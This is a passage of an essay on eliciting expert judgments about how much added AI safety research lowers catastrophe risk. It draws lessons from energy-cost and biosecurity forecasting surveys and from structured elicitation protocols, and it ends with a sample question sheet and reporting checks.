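The critics were right about the 1.6%, since a funder deciding what to pay needs the mean. But the author was right that the distribution matters, and it can matter even more for the value of research than for the risk itself. Suppose the baseline risk is 50% and doubling research divides the odds of catastrophe by 1.066. If the outcome is a toss-up, the doubling removes 1.6 percentage points of risk. If AI is instead equally likely to be easy to make safe (a 1% risk) or nearly impossible (a 99% risk), the baseline is still 50%, but the doubling removes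 only 0.06 points on average, which makes the research worth 25 times less.

A survey that asks only for the overall risk can't distinguish these cases, because both respondents would say 50%. The spread between people's answers doesn't distinguish them either, since each person may be unsure which kind of world they live in. Respondents also need to say whether anyone can change what makes the problem hard. If AI is nearly impossible to make safe only when careless companies build it, governance researchers might greatly improve the odds.

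### Publishing the answers without combining them

Organisers can publish every answer on a logarithmic scale, separately for each group and with counts of the zeros and negative answers, so that readers can choose which average to use. A single figure for the adversarial collaboration would hide the division between its participants. The mean of the two groups' final medians is 10% and the geometric mean is 1.5%, and neither represents the view of a typical sceptic or a typical concerned expert.

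Funders can compare each answer with the number of microdooms a hire must avert to justify its cost. At the same price of $1 million per microdoom, that number is 0.75 for the researcher in the earlier example. Three of the five invented respondents would approve of that hire, and two would still approve if it cost ten times as much. But counting approvals ignores how large each estimate is. A $20 million hire is worth making only if the respondent who said 100 is right, yet its expected value is still slightly positive if all five are equally likely to be right.

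The published data should also include each respondent's baseline risk, the amount of research they expect, and the share of the risk that doubling that research would avert. Without these, readers have to multiply separate averages, which gives the wrong result when the inputs are correlated. With the full data, a reader who trusts safety researchers about research but superforecasters about the risk can recalculate the result using each group's answers.

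## How similar judgments have worked for energy research and biosecurity

Governments that fund energy research, like funders of AI safety, need to know how much better the results will be if they spend more. From about 2007, groups led by Laura Díaz Anadón at Harvard, Valentina Bosetti in Italy, Erin Baker in Massachusetts and others asked experts what solar, nuclear and other technologies would cost under different research budgets. More recently, biosecurity researchers asked experts how much safeguards would reduce the risk of an epidemic. Analysts can now compare some of these forecasts with what happened, which nobody can do for forecasts of an AI safety researcher's effect on the risk of catastrophe.

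### Sixty nuclear experts

*Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2010 survey of 30 American and 30 European specialists from companies, government laboratories and universities. Each spent two to five hours on an online questionnaire, which included current research budgets, recent cost estimates and advice on avoiding overconfidence. The experts estimated what it would cost in 2030 to build three kinds of reactor: large reactors like those already on the market, the next generation of designs, and small modular reactors.

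The experts estimated the future cost of nuclear power under several levels of public research spending. In the baseline scenario, spending stayed at $466 million a year in the United States or $800 million in the European Union. Each expert also recommended a budget, then estimated costs for half that budget, the full amount and ten times as much (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013, *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*). For each scenario, they gave a middle estimate (the 50th percentile), a low estimate that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high (the 10th percentile), and a high estimate that they thought had a 10% chance of being too low (the 90th percentile).

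Nearly all the experts wanted much more money for nuclear research, most often 2.5 to 3 times the current budget. Yet they expected it to have little effect on costs. Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues summarised the answers with the formula

cost with new budget ÷ cost with current budget = (new budget ÷ current budget)^β,

where β is a small negative number. Each doubling of the budget then removes the same share of the remaining cost, 1 − 2^β, much as some of the AI safety models assume that each doubling of effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. The best fit was 1.36% per doubling for reactors like those on the market and about 5.1% for the other two kinds. If a next-generation plant would cost $5,000 per kilowatt with the current budget, doubling the budget would save about $260.

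The experts wanted the money mainly for other benefits, such as safer reactors and better waste management. Similarly, someone who thinks more AI safety research would do little to reduce the risk of extinction may still value it for preventing smaller disasters. A survey only about extinction would not measure that value.

Anadón and colleagues also checked whether the experts had favoured their own projects, and found little correlation between their specialties and the areas they wanted to fund. But that check can't detect a bias shared by everyone who works on nuclear power, and a survey of AI safety researchers would have the same limitation.

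In April 2011, eighteen of the experts met in Venice, where they saw everyone's answers and could change their own. Although the Fukushima accident had happened only weeks before, few changed their cost estimates, and those who did changed them only slightly.

### Background and method

Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini combined these answers with those of 12 experts whom a team at Carnegie Mellon University had surveyed in person, bringing the total to 67 experts. On average, experts from industry expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and experts from public institutions expected costs 14% higher. Americans' estimates were about 22% lower than Europeans', perhaps because Europe had built reactors and gone over budget more recently.

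These gaps are large compared with the predicted effect of research. In the same statistical model, the gap between industry and academic experts is as large as the effect of multiplying the research budget by about 40. A government that asked academics about the current budget and industry experts about a doubled one would have concluded that more research makes reactors more expensive.

The survey avoided this mistake by asking each expert to estimate the outcome both with and without the extra money. An expert who is pessimistic about costs will be pessimistic in both estimates, so comparing them cancels out much of the pessimism. When Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini allowed for differences in experts' general optimism, the predicted saving from a doubling fell only slightly, from 5.7% to about 5.3%.

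They reported the 5.7% as 8%, apparently because they multiplied their coefficient of 0.084 by a 100% increase in the budget. That shortcut works for small increases, but for a doubling the coefficient implies 1 − 2^−0.084, or 5.7%. Even the corrected figure is higher than the earlier study's estimate for any of the three kinds of reactor. All the answers about larger budgets came from the same survey, so the difference must come from the analysis.

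*Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini, 2017) made a larger comparison, covering 16 elicitations and 169 experts on nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. It measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, divided by the 50th. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, mostly because they named lower best-case costs. Interviewers may have pushed them to consider more possibilities. But experts weren't randomly assigned to a method, so those who agreed to an interview may have been more open-minded to begin with.

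Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of experts from private companies. But whether academics were more optimistic depended on the technology. Their best-case costs were lower than industry's for nuclear power and carbon capture, and higher for biofuels. For solar power, the two groups hardly differed. An analyst who corrected every academic's forecast upwards because of the nuclear results would have made the biofuel forecasts worse. This is a reason not to adjust AI safety researchers' answers by a standard amount for their presumed optimism.

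Nemet and colleagues also had to reconcile different meanings of a "high" research budget. In some surveys it meant twice current spending. In the Harvard nuclear survey it meant ten times what each expert recommended, so for an expert who wanted to triple spending, it meant thirty times the current level.

### How the cost forecasts turned out

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked forecasts up to ten years old against 2019 costs for six technologies. These were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two devices for making hydrogen, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*

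Meng, Way and colleagues compared the experts with simple models that extend past trends. Some assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, and others that they fall by a fixed percentage each year. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods were too pessimistic about almost all the technologies. The team warned against concluding from so few technologies that models generally beat experts, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

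Experts can all err in the same direction, as they did with wind power. In a 2015 survey, wind specialists estimated future costs in a low-cost scenario, and thought there was only a 10% chance that actual costs would be even lower. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) found in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* that the cost of onshore wind power had fallen by 28% to 36% by 2019, more than the median expert expected even in that scenario. Governments had started to make developers compete in auctions, and manufacturers had built larger turbines sooner than the experts foresaw. Cheaper loans and materials, which the organisers had told the experts to ignore, explained only a small part of the gap. Surveying more specialists would not have helped much, because the same changes would have surprised them too.

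Trend models predicted onshore wind costs no better than the experts did. Wiser and colleagues found that the more accurate experts had been more optimistic and had given wider ranges, while the kind of organisation they worked for made no difference. Costs fell unusually fast, which favoured the optimists, so this result doesn't mean they will do better next time.

Battery forecasts have been even less accurate. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts indicated that battery packs for electric trucks would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), prices reached that level in 2024.

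A newer method is to ask experts about things they can judge more reliably. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much they need customising for each project. They then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants, 83% to 100% of the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs. AI safety researchers could presumably rate the difficulty of a research problem in the same way, but there is no record of averted catastrophes to match those ratings against.

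### Whether the extra money did what experts predicted

These checks all test whether the experts predicted costs correctly, but not whether they were right about the effect of a larger research budget, which corresponds to the effect of adding AI safety researchers.

Suppose that in 2015 an expert forecast that wind power would cost $100 per unit in 2019 with current research spending and $95 with twice as much. Spending then stayed the same, and the cost fell to $70. The cost forecast was badly wrong, but the expert may still have been right that doubling the research would have saved another 5%. If the government had doubled its spending and the cost had fallen to $70, the research would have looked very successful, even if auctions and larger turbines had caused most of the drop. In either case, nobody can observe what the cost would have been under the other budget.

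*The Future Prospects of Energy Technologies* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues) compares what experts expect from research spending with studies of its past effects. But governments may spend more on technologies that are already improving, in which case the historical record would exaggerate what the spending achieved.

### Safeguards against an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute used paired scenarios to study a rare kind of disaster, human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of such an epidemic in 2028. The participants then estimated it again for 13 scenarios about what AI models might be able to do, and for some scenarios with safeguards.

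| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' weights private and stop users from tricking the models into giving dangerous help, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Going by the medians, these measures would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points, or 68%, almost cancelling the increase from AI. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers on how AI would change the risk.

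Individual answers to this kind of question vary widely. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters and experts a nearly identical question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Two people at the ends of that range could agree that safeguards would remove 68% of the risk and still disagree by a factor of 200 about how many deaths this would prevent.

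Nobody has been able to check the predicted effect of the safeguards, but another of the study's forecasts quickly proved wrong. The median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

That result is also an indirect check on the scenario answers. The experts had said that if AI passed this test, the annual risk would be 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after AI had passed it, and the median was still 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, and some in the later one may not have heard about the test. But people may also give an event more weight when they imagine it for a survey than when it has happened. If so, experts asked to imagine a doubling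 of AI safety research could exaggerate its effect.

Reading these answers as effects can also overstate those effects. If AI passes a hard virology test, it has probably improved at many other things, so the higher risk is not all due to virology skills. Likewise, a world whose governments require DNA screening is probably more careful in other ways. As with Bensinger's ideal research effort, someone asked to imagine twice as much AI safety research may credit the researchers with the benefits of a more cautious world.

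### A predicted effect that someone could check

The survey by Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial, a rare case where researchers could check a predicted effect directly. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the rest to use the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Before seeing the results, the forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

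| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the internet-only group was about five percentage points too high. The medians for the two groups implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 points, but in the trial the rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. So the forecasters were roughly right about how well novices would do without AI, but much further off about how much AI would help.

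The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI. Its percentages are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77, while the forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes. The trial is also weak evidence about the stronger models available now.

The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the virologists were furthest off. But the virologists' medians implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, which is nearer to the result than the superforecasters' 2.0. With only 17 virologists, this could easily be chance. Still, a good record of forecasting outcomes doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting an intervention's effects, which is the skill an AI safety survey would rely on if it gave superforecasters extra weight.

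Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial had measured what AI added to novices' laboratory skills in mid-2025, but the forecasters still had to judge how much those skills affect the risk of an outbreak. Similarly, if a trial measured what added AI safety researchers produce, forecasters would still have to judge how much that work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

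### What a survey about AI safety could borrow

Paired scenarios are the most useful method to borrow. A survey could ask each respondent for the risk of catastrophe if funders spend $500 million a year on AI safety research until 2030, and again if they spend $1 billion a year. It should give a reason for the increase that is unrelated to the danger, such as an unexpected bequest, so that respondents don't assume the world is also more cautious in the second scenario.

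Pairing does more to prevent errors in the relative reduction than in the absolute one. If someone overstates both risks by a factor of two, their estimate of the absolute reduction also doubles, but their estimate of the relative reduction stays the same.

Stating a budget in dollars also prevents confusion over what counts as "high" spending and makes the organisers decide what the money buys. At $150,000 a year each, an extra $500 million would pay for about 3,300 researchers. If each also used $600,000 of AI, it would pay for fewer than 700.

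Percentiles are harder to use for AI catastrophe than for energy research. A reactor will have some cost, so over many forecasts one can count how often costs fall below experts' 10th percentiles. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and an expert's 10th percentile for its probability describes how much their own opinion might change. Percentiles make more sense for quantities that someone will eventually measure, such as the share of planted sabotage attempts that a monitoring system catches in 2030 under each budget.

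Such measurements would give AI safety experts some of the feedback that energy experts get. Wiser and colleagues learned within five years that the wind forecasts had been too pessimistic, so their next survey dropped the default figure for current costs, which might have anchored the earlier answers.

The biosecurity experts also had an easier task because they knew what the safeguards were. They could think through how someone might order dangerous DNA and whether screening would stop the order. Experts asked about doubling the number of researchers don't know what the added researchers would work on or what they would achieve. Organisers could make the question more definite by naming a result, such as a method that reliably detects when an AI system is deceiving its users, and asking how much the risk would fall if companies used it. They would also have to ask how much the added researchers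 would raise the chance of achieving that result in time. If using the method would avert 10% of catastrophes, and doubling the field would raise the chance of having it in time by five percentage points, the doubling would avert 0.5% of catastrophes through that method. The added researchers would also work on other things, and organisers can't name results that nobody has thought of yet.

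## Running and checking a full elicitation

After choosing a question and respondents, organisers have to decide whether respondents will discuss their answers and whether every answer will count equally. Formal protocols fix both choices in advance, so that organisers can't pick the method that gives the result they like.

### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the 1980s. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) sets out its steps.

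For every quantity, an expert gives a median, a low value that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. About nine in ten true values should then fall between the low and high values. Suppose three of the true values on ten test questions fall outside the expert's ranges. An expert with sound ranges would miss three or more about 7% of the time, so the accuracy score is about 0.07. Four misses would give a score of about 0.01, and five would give about 0.002.

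A second score rewards narrow ranges, because a range that covers everything is useless. The organisers multiply the two scores, exclude experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and weight the rest by their combined scores. Accuracy scores vary by orders of magnitude, while narrowness scores vary by only about a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

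Researchers have used the model for a question much like the one about added safety researchers. Nine experts estimated how much fishing and other activities the Great Lakes would have supported if ocean-going ships had never brought in invasive species. Nobody can observe that world, so the 13 test questions were about real quantities, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, which government agencies published later. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and the model gave seven of the nine no weight. Counting all nine equally would have barely changed the median estimates but made the ranges 34% wider on average.

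Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 such studies with 516 experts, of whom only 133 had an accuracy score above 0.05. They calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. It did better because it gave narrower ranges, although its average accuracy score was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54). The errors in its medians were also about 40% smaller.

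Cooke has an interest in the method's success, but the result is hard to dismiss. It covers only the test questions, though, because most answers to the questions people cared about stayed unknown.

Giving famous researchers more weight is not a substitute for writing test questions. Colson and Cooke report that weighting by citations can produce very inaccurate results, and that experts' ratings of each other correlate with years of experience and publications but not with performance.

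### The Sheffield framework and IDEA

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, a facilitator asks each expert for a private probability distribution, leads a discussion of the differences, and then helps the group agree on a single distribution. In *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, O'Hagan (2023) explains that the group tries to agree on what a rational impartial observer would think after hearing the discussion, so members don't all have to believe the result themselves. Version 4 of O'Hagan's *SHELF* adds a way to estimate one quantity given the value of another, which would be useful if the effect of added researchers depends on when advanced AI arrives.

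A single distribution is convenient for a model, but Colson and Cooke warn that methods relying on group interaction do not always overcome troublesome group dynamics. The framework also suits some disagreements better than others. After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration still had medians of 0.12% and 20%. Having them agree on one distribution would have hidden the gap between the two groups, which was the most important finding.

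Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes a procedure whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The organisers recruit a varied group, and each member studies the problem alone and gives a private first estimate. Members then see the group's estimates and join a facilitated discussion to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. They don't have to agree or change their answers. Finally, each member gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average the second estimates.

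Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, tested the IDEA protocol on geopolitical events and found that it did well against a simple average and a prediction market. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 participants in eight groups forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef whose outcomes were known soon enough to check the forecasts. SHELF seems to have no comparable collection of scored studies.

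*Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making* found that almost all the recommendations in existing guidelines have little empirical support. It still favours asking experts individually and asking about observable quantities.

IDEA is the best starting point for a survey about added safety researchers because it keeps disagreements visible while letting people correct misreadings. Organisers can add test questions, as Hemming has done in ecology.

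### Recent uses in AI risk modelling

The nonprofit SaferAI has used IDEA to estimate how much language models help cybercriminals. In a two-hour pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues told security experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware on its own (*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, 2025). The experts then estimated the chance if the group had a model that could solve a particular hacking puzzle. For each of five puzzles, they had seven and a half minutes to estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

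Seven people answered every question, and two participants' answers were discarded because they had misread what was asked. Murray and colleagues had also split the experts into two groups. One group concluded that a model able to solve hard puzzles would greatly help unskilled criminals. The other decided that success on tidy puzzles is weak evidence about real attacks, which are messier, and gave lower estimates. Anyone who had watched only one group might have taken its agreement as a sign of accuracy, so a survey that includes discussion should run at least two groups.

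Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. A single model of a ransomware attack required 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons, which took weeks or months. One expert estimated a risk factor with AI at a third of the figure supplied for the same factor without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The team advised against using its exact numbers for decisions.

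It also had a language model play five invented experts. The model's estimates of probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. It sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help criminals less. Simulated experts could help organisers find confusing questions before human experts spend time on them. But they are a poor source of estimates about added researchers, because a model that has read the few published figures may repeat them.

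*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent survey to one about added effort. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated the five-year chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this for "business as usual" and again for a world with "pragmatic mitigations".

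| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual | With mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | About 44% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | About 58% |

The absolute reductions are almost the same, but the relative reductions differ. What caused them is also unclear, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", to avoid anchoring people on a budget. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. A funder who wants to know what extra researchers achieve needs a more specific scenario.

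### What test questions can check

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed why models of AI catastrophe risk can't be checked this way.

Test questions about safety research therefore have to cover related matters. Organisers could ask what share of planted sabotage attempts a monitoring system caught in an experiment whose results aren't published yet, or how many of last year's fellows at a training programme now work in the field. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable. Colson and Cooke cite a 1988 study by Cooke and two colleagues, which found that experts do no better on such questions than other people and that their scores don't predict how well they judge their own subject.

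A respondent who does well on such questions probably knows the research and how uncertain its results are. That is useful to know, but the same person may have no idea whether the baseline risk is 10% or 0.1%. In the Great Lakes study, the test questions were about the same fish as the imagined scenario, but no test about monitoring systems is as closely related to human extinction.

Performance weights could also determine the result on questions that the test didn't cover. Suppose two of nine respondents receive all the weight because they know the monitoring experiments well, and both happen to put the baseline risk below 0.2%. The survey would then report a tiny effect for added researchers because of risk estimates that nobody had checked. Organisers should use the weights for quantities like those in the test, and publish an equally weighted result for everything that depends on the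 probability of catastrophe.

Some test questions should ask how much a change affected an outcome, as well as what the outcome was, because the forecasters in the biosecurity trial predicted how well novices would do without AI much better than they predicted the effect of AI. For example, a question could ask how many more errors a team found after adding a second reviewer.

### A question sheet

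The sheet below asks for each estimate in a fixed order. The answers are those of an invented respondent.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI catastrophe means human extinction or permanent loss of human control, caused by AI, before 2100. About 2,000 people will work full time on preventing it until 2036. Is anything unclear? | No |
| 2 | What is the probability of an AI catastrophe? | 10% |
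| 3 | An unexpected bequest doubles the total effort, to 4,000 equally able people with the same AI tools per person. What is the probability now? | 9.5% |
| 4 | Out of every 100 catastrophes that would happen with 2,000 people, how many would the doubled effort prevent? | 10 |
| 5 | How likely is it that the doubling would raise the risk, and to what level? | 20% likely, to 10.5% |
| 6 | Instead of the bequest, one more person of average ability joins until 2036. By how much does the probability fall? | 1 in 10,000 |
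| 7 | What are your main reasons? | Companies will use good methods, but the methods may come too late |
| 8 | What could you learn by 2030 that would most change your answer to question 2? How likely is it, and what would you answer in each case? | A monitor that catches nearly all sabotage. 40% likely. 6% if it exists, 11% if not |

Question 4 should appear on a new page, or respondents will calculate the answer from the previous two instead of thinking about it again.

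The answer to question 3 already allows for harm. If there is a 20% chance that the risk rises to 10.5%, it must fall to 9.25% on average in the other cases to give 9.5% overall. An analyst who subtracted the harm from the 0.5-point reduction would count it twice. Asking about harm separately is still useful, because two people who say 9.5% may disagree about whether funders should avoid some kinds of research.

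### Where the answers conflict

According to questions 2 and 3, doubling the field lowers the risk by half a percentage point, or 5,000 microdooms. Under logarithmic returns, one more person averts

5,000 ÷ (2,000 × ln 2) ≈ 3.6 microdooms.

The respondent's direct answer, 1 in 10,000, is 100 microdooms, about 28 times more. The relative reductions also conflict, because a fall from 10% to 9.5% is a 5% relative reduction, but the answer to question 4 was 10%.

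A different assumption about returns can't easily explain the gap. If the first 50 newcomers averted 100 microdooms each, they would achieve everything the respondent expects from all 2,000, and the other 1,950 would have to add nothing.

The respondent may have misread question 6 and meant that one person removes 1 in 10,000 of the risk. One ten-thousandth of 10% is 10 microdooms. If they also trust their answer of 10% to question 4 more than the 9.5%, the doubling removes a full percentage point, and the next person averts 7.2 microdooms. The two estimates would then nearly agree. But this is a guess about what the respondent meant, and an analyst who made these corrections without saying so would be replacing the respondent's judgement with their own.

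Question 8 allows another check. Today's estimate should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. Here the average is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 11% = 9%, close enough to the 10% in question 2 that rounding could explain the difference.

### Returning the conflict without steering

The organisers should first ask the respondent what they were picturing in question 6, before any arithmetic can influence the reply. They can then send a message like this:

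> You said that doubling the field would lower the risk from 10% to 9.5%. That would prevent 5 of every 100 catastrophes, but you separately said 10. If each doubling has the same effect, that answer also means that one more person lowers the risk by about 3.6 in a million, but you separately said 1 in 10,000, which is 100 in a million. You can change any of these answers or leave them all as they are. If our calculation misses something you had in mind, please tell us.

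The message doesn't identify a wrong answer or mention anyone else's estimate. Organisers should randomise which figure comes first, because the last number a person reads can become an anchor. They should also decide before the survey how large a gap triggers the message, such as a factor of three. They should send it whether the direct answer is higher or lower than the calculated one, because querying only the high answers would tend to bring those down while mistaken low ones stayed, which would lower the panel's estimate.

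Some respondents will not resolve the conflict between their answers. The organisers should keep those answers and report both figures, here 3.6 and 100 microdooms, since that wide range reflects what the person believes. They should also keep the original answers of respondents who revise, because consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate and people may change whichever number they care about least.

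### Signs of an untrustworthy result

If many respondents still give direct and calculated answers that differ by more than a factor of ten after seeing the message, they probably have no stable view about the effect of one added person. The organisers should then report only the effect of doubling the field.

Another warning sign is answers that cluster on a figure printed on the form. Some clustering on round numbers is normal, but it is more worrying if half the panel chooses the number in the instructions' worked example. Randomly splitting the panel and giving each half a different example would show whether the cluster moves with the example.

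Organisers can also test how stable the answers are by asking some respondents again after a month, without showing them their earlier answers. The study by Saeri and colleagues doesn't provide this test, because its later rounds started with people's previous answers filled in. Suppose that first answers have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude across the panel, and that the change between each person's two answers has the same standard deviation. If the errors in the two answers are independent, half of the apparent disagreement between experts, measured as variance, comes from instability in each expert's own answers.

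The conclusion may also rest on one person's very high answer. Recalculating the result with each person left out in turn is quick and should be routine. Performance weights need a similar check. In a 20-expert study of melting ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with three of the 16 test questions left out each time. Depending on which questions they left out, each of seven experts could receive none of the weight or all of it.

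Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar check on a model's inputs. If the result barely changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input matters little. The estimated risk reduction from added researchers is proportional to the baseline risk, so any error in the baseline produces an equal percentage error in the estimate.

### What a report should publish

Readers can repeat these checks only if they have the materials. Besides the list of invited people and the separate results for each group, a report should include:

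- the complete question sheet, with every instruction, example and background document that respondents saw
- each person's first and revised answers, with their reasons and any message about a conflict
- the formula that converts a doubling into one person, and results under at least one other assumption about returns
- everyone whose answers the organisers excluded, why, and what the result would have been with them included
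- the plan for analysing the answers, dated before the first one arrived
- the results of the retest and of leaving each person out

SaferAI's pilot shows why first answers and reasons are worth publishing. In its table of anonymous estimates, one expert went from 75% to 30% on the first puzzle after the discussion, while the other two in the group started and finished at about 25%. A reader who saw only the final figures would think the three had roughly agreed from the start. Safety researchers' responses are harder to publish in full, because the field is small and colleagues may recognise someone from their reasons. Respondents should be able to approve the wording of their reasons before publication.

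The report should also list what would make it out of date. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted modellers to record the assumption behind each number and to update when evidence overturns an assumption, rather than on a fixed date. For the invented respondent, an obvious reason to update would be news that companies have declined to use a safety method that works.

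### Forecasts that someone can score

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and wrote 75 forecasting questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view. The method favours questions that score well on both likelihood and effect, because an event that would change people's views a lot is of little use if it will almost certainly never happen. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites.

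Even the best question in the comparison earned only about 6% of the maximum possible score, so no single event is likely to settle much. But respondents commit in advance to how they would change their estimates, so in 2030 the organisers can ask the invented respondent for the baseline risk again and check whether it has moved to 6% or 11% as promised. In the biosecurity surveys, forecasters gave a much smaller risk after AI passed a virology test than an earlier panel had predicted for that case.

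Besides these questions about risk, a survey on added researchers needs forecasts of what research will produce with different numbers of staff. It could ask how likely it is that a public test will show a monitor catching 95% of planted sabotage by the end of 2029 if 200 people work on the problem, and again if 400 do. If a respondent says 30% and 45%, and about 200 people end up working on it, the organisers score the 30% forecast. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, the penalty is 0.49 if the monitor succeeds and 0.09 if it doesn't. A good score on one forecast could be luck, so the survey should ask about a few dozen research results.

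This checks only the forecast for the staffing level that occurs. The respondent's estimate of the effect of extra staff is the difference between 30% and 45%, and checking it requires an experiment. A funder could take a group of similar research projects, choose half at random and pay for one more researcher on each of those. Before the trial, respondents would predict how many projects in each half will meet a stated goal within two years.

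Such a trial would have to be large. If 40% of ordinary projects succeed and an extra person raises that to 60%, a trial with 20 projects in each half would produce, on average, 8 successes against 12, a gap that could easily be chance. With 100 in each half, the average would be 40 against 60, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Two hundred comparable projects are hard to find among senior researchers, but fellowship programmes expected to train more than 2,000 people in 2026, and most of these fellows work on short projects with a clear end date.
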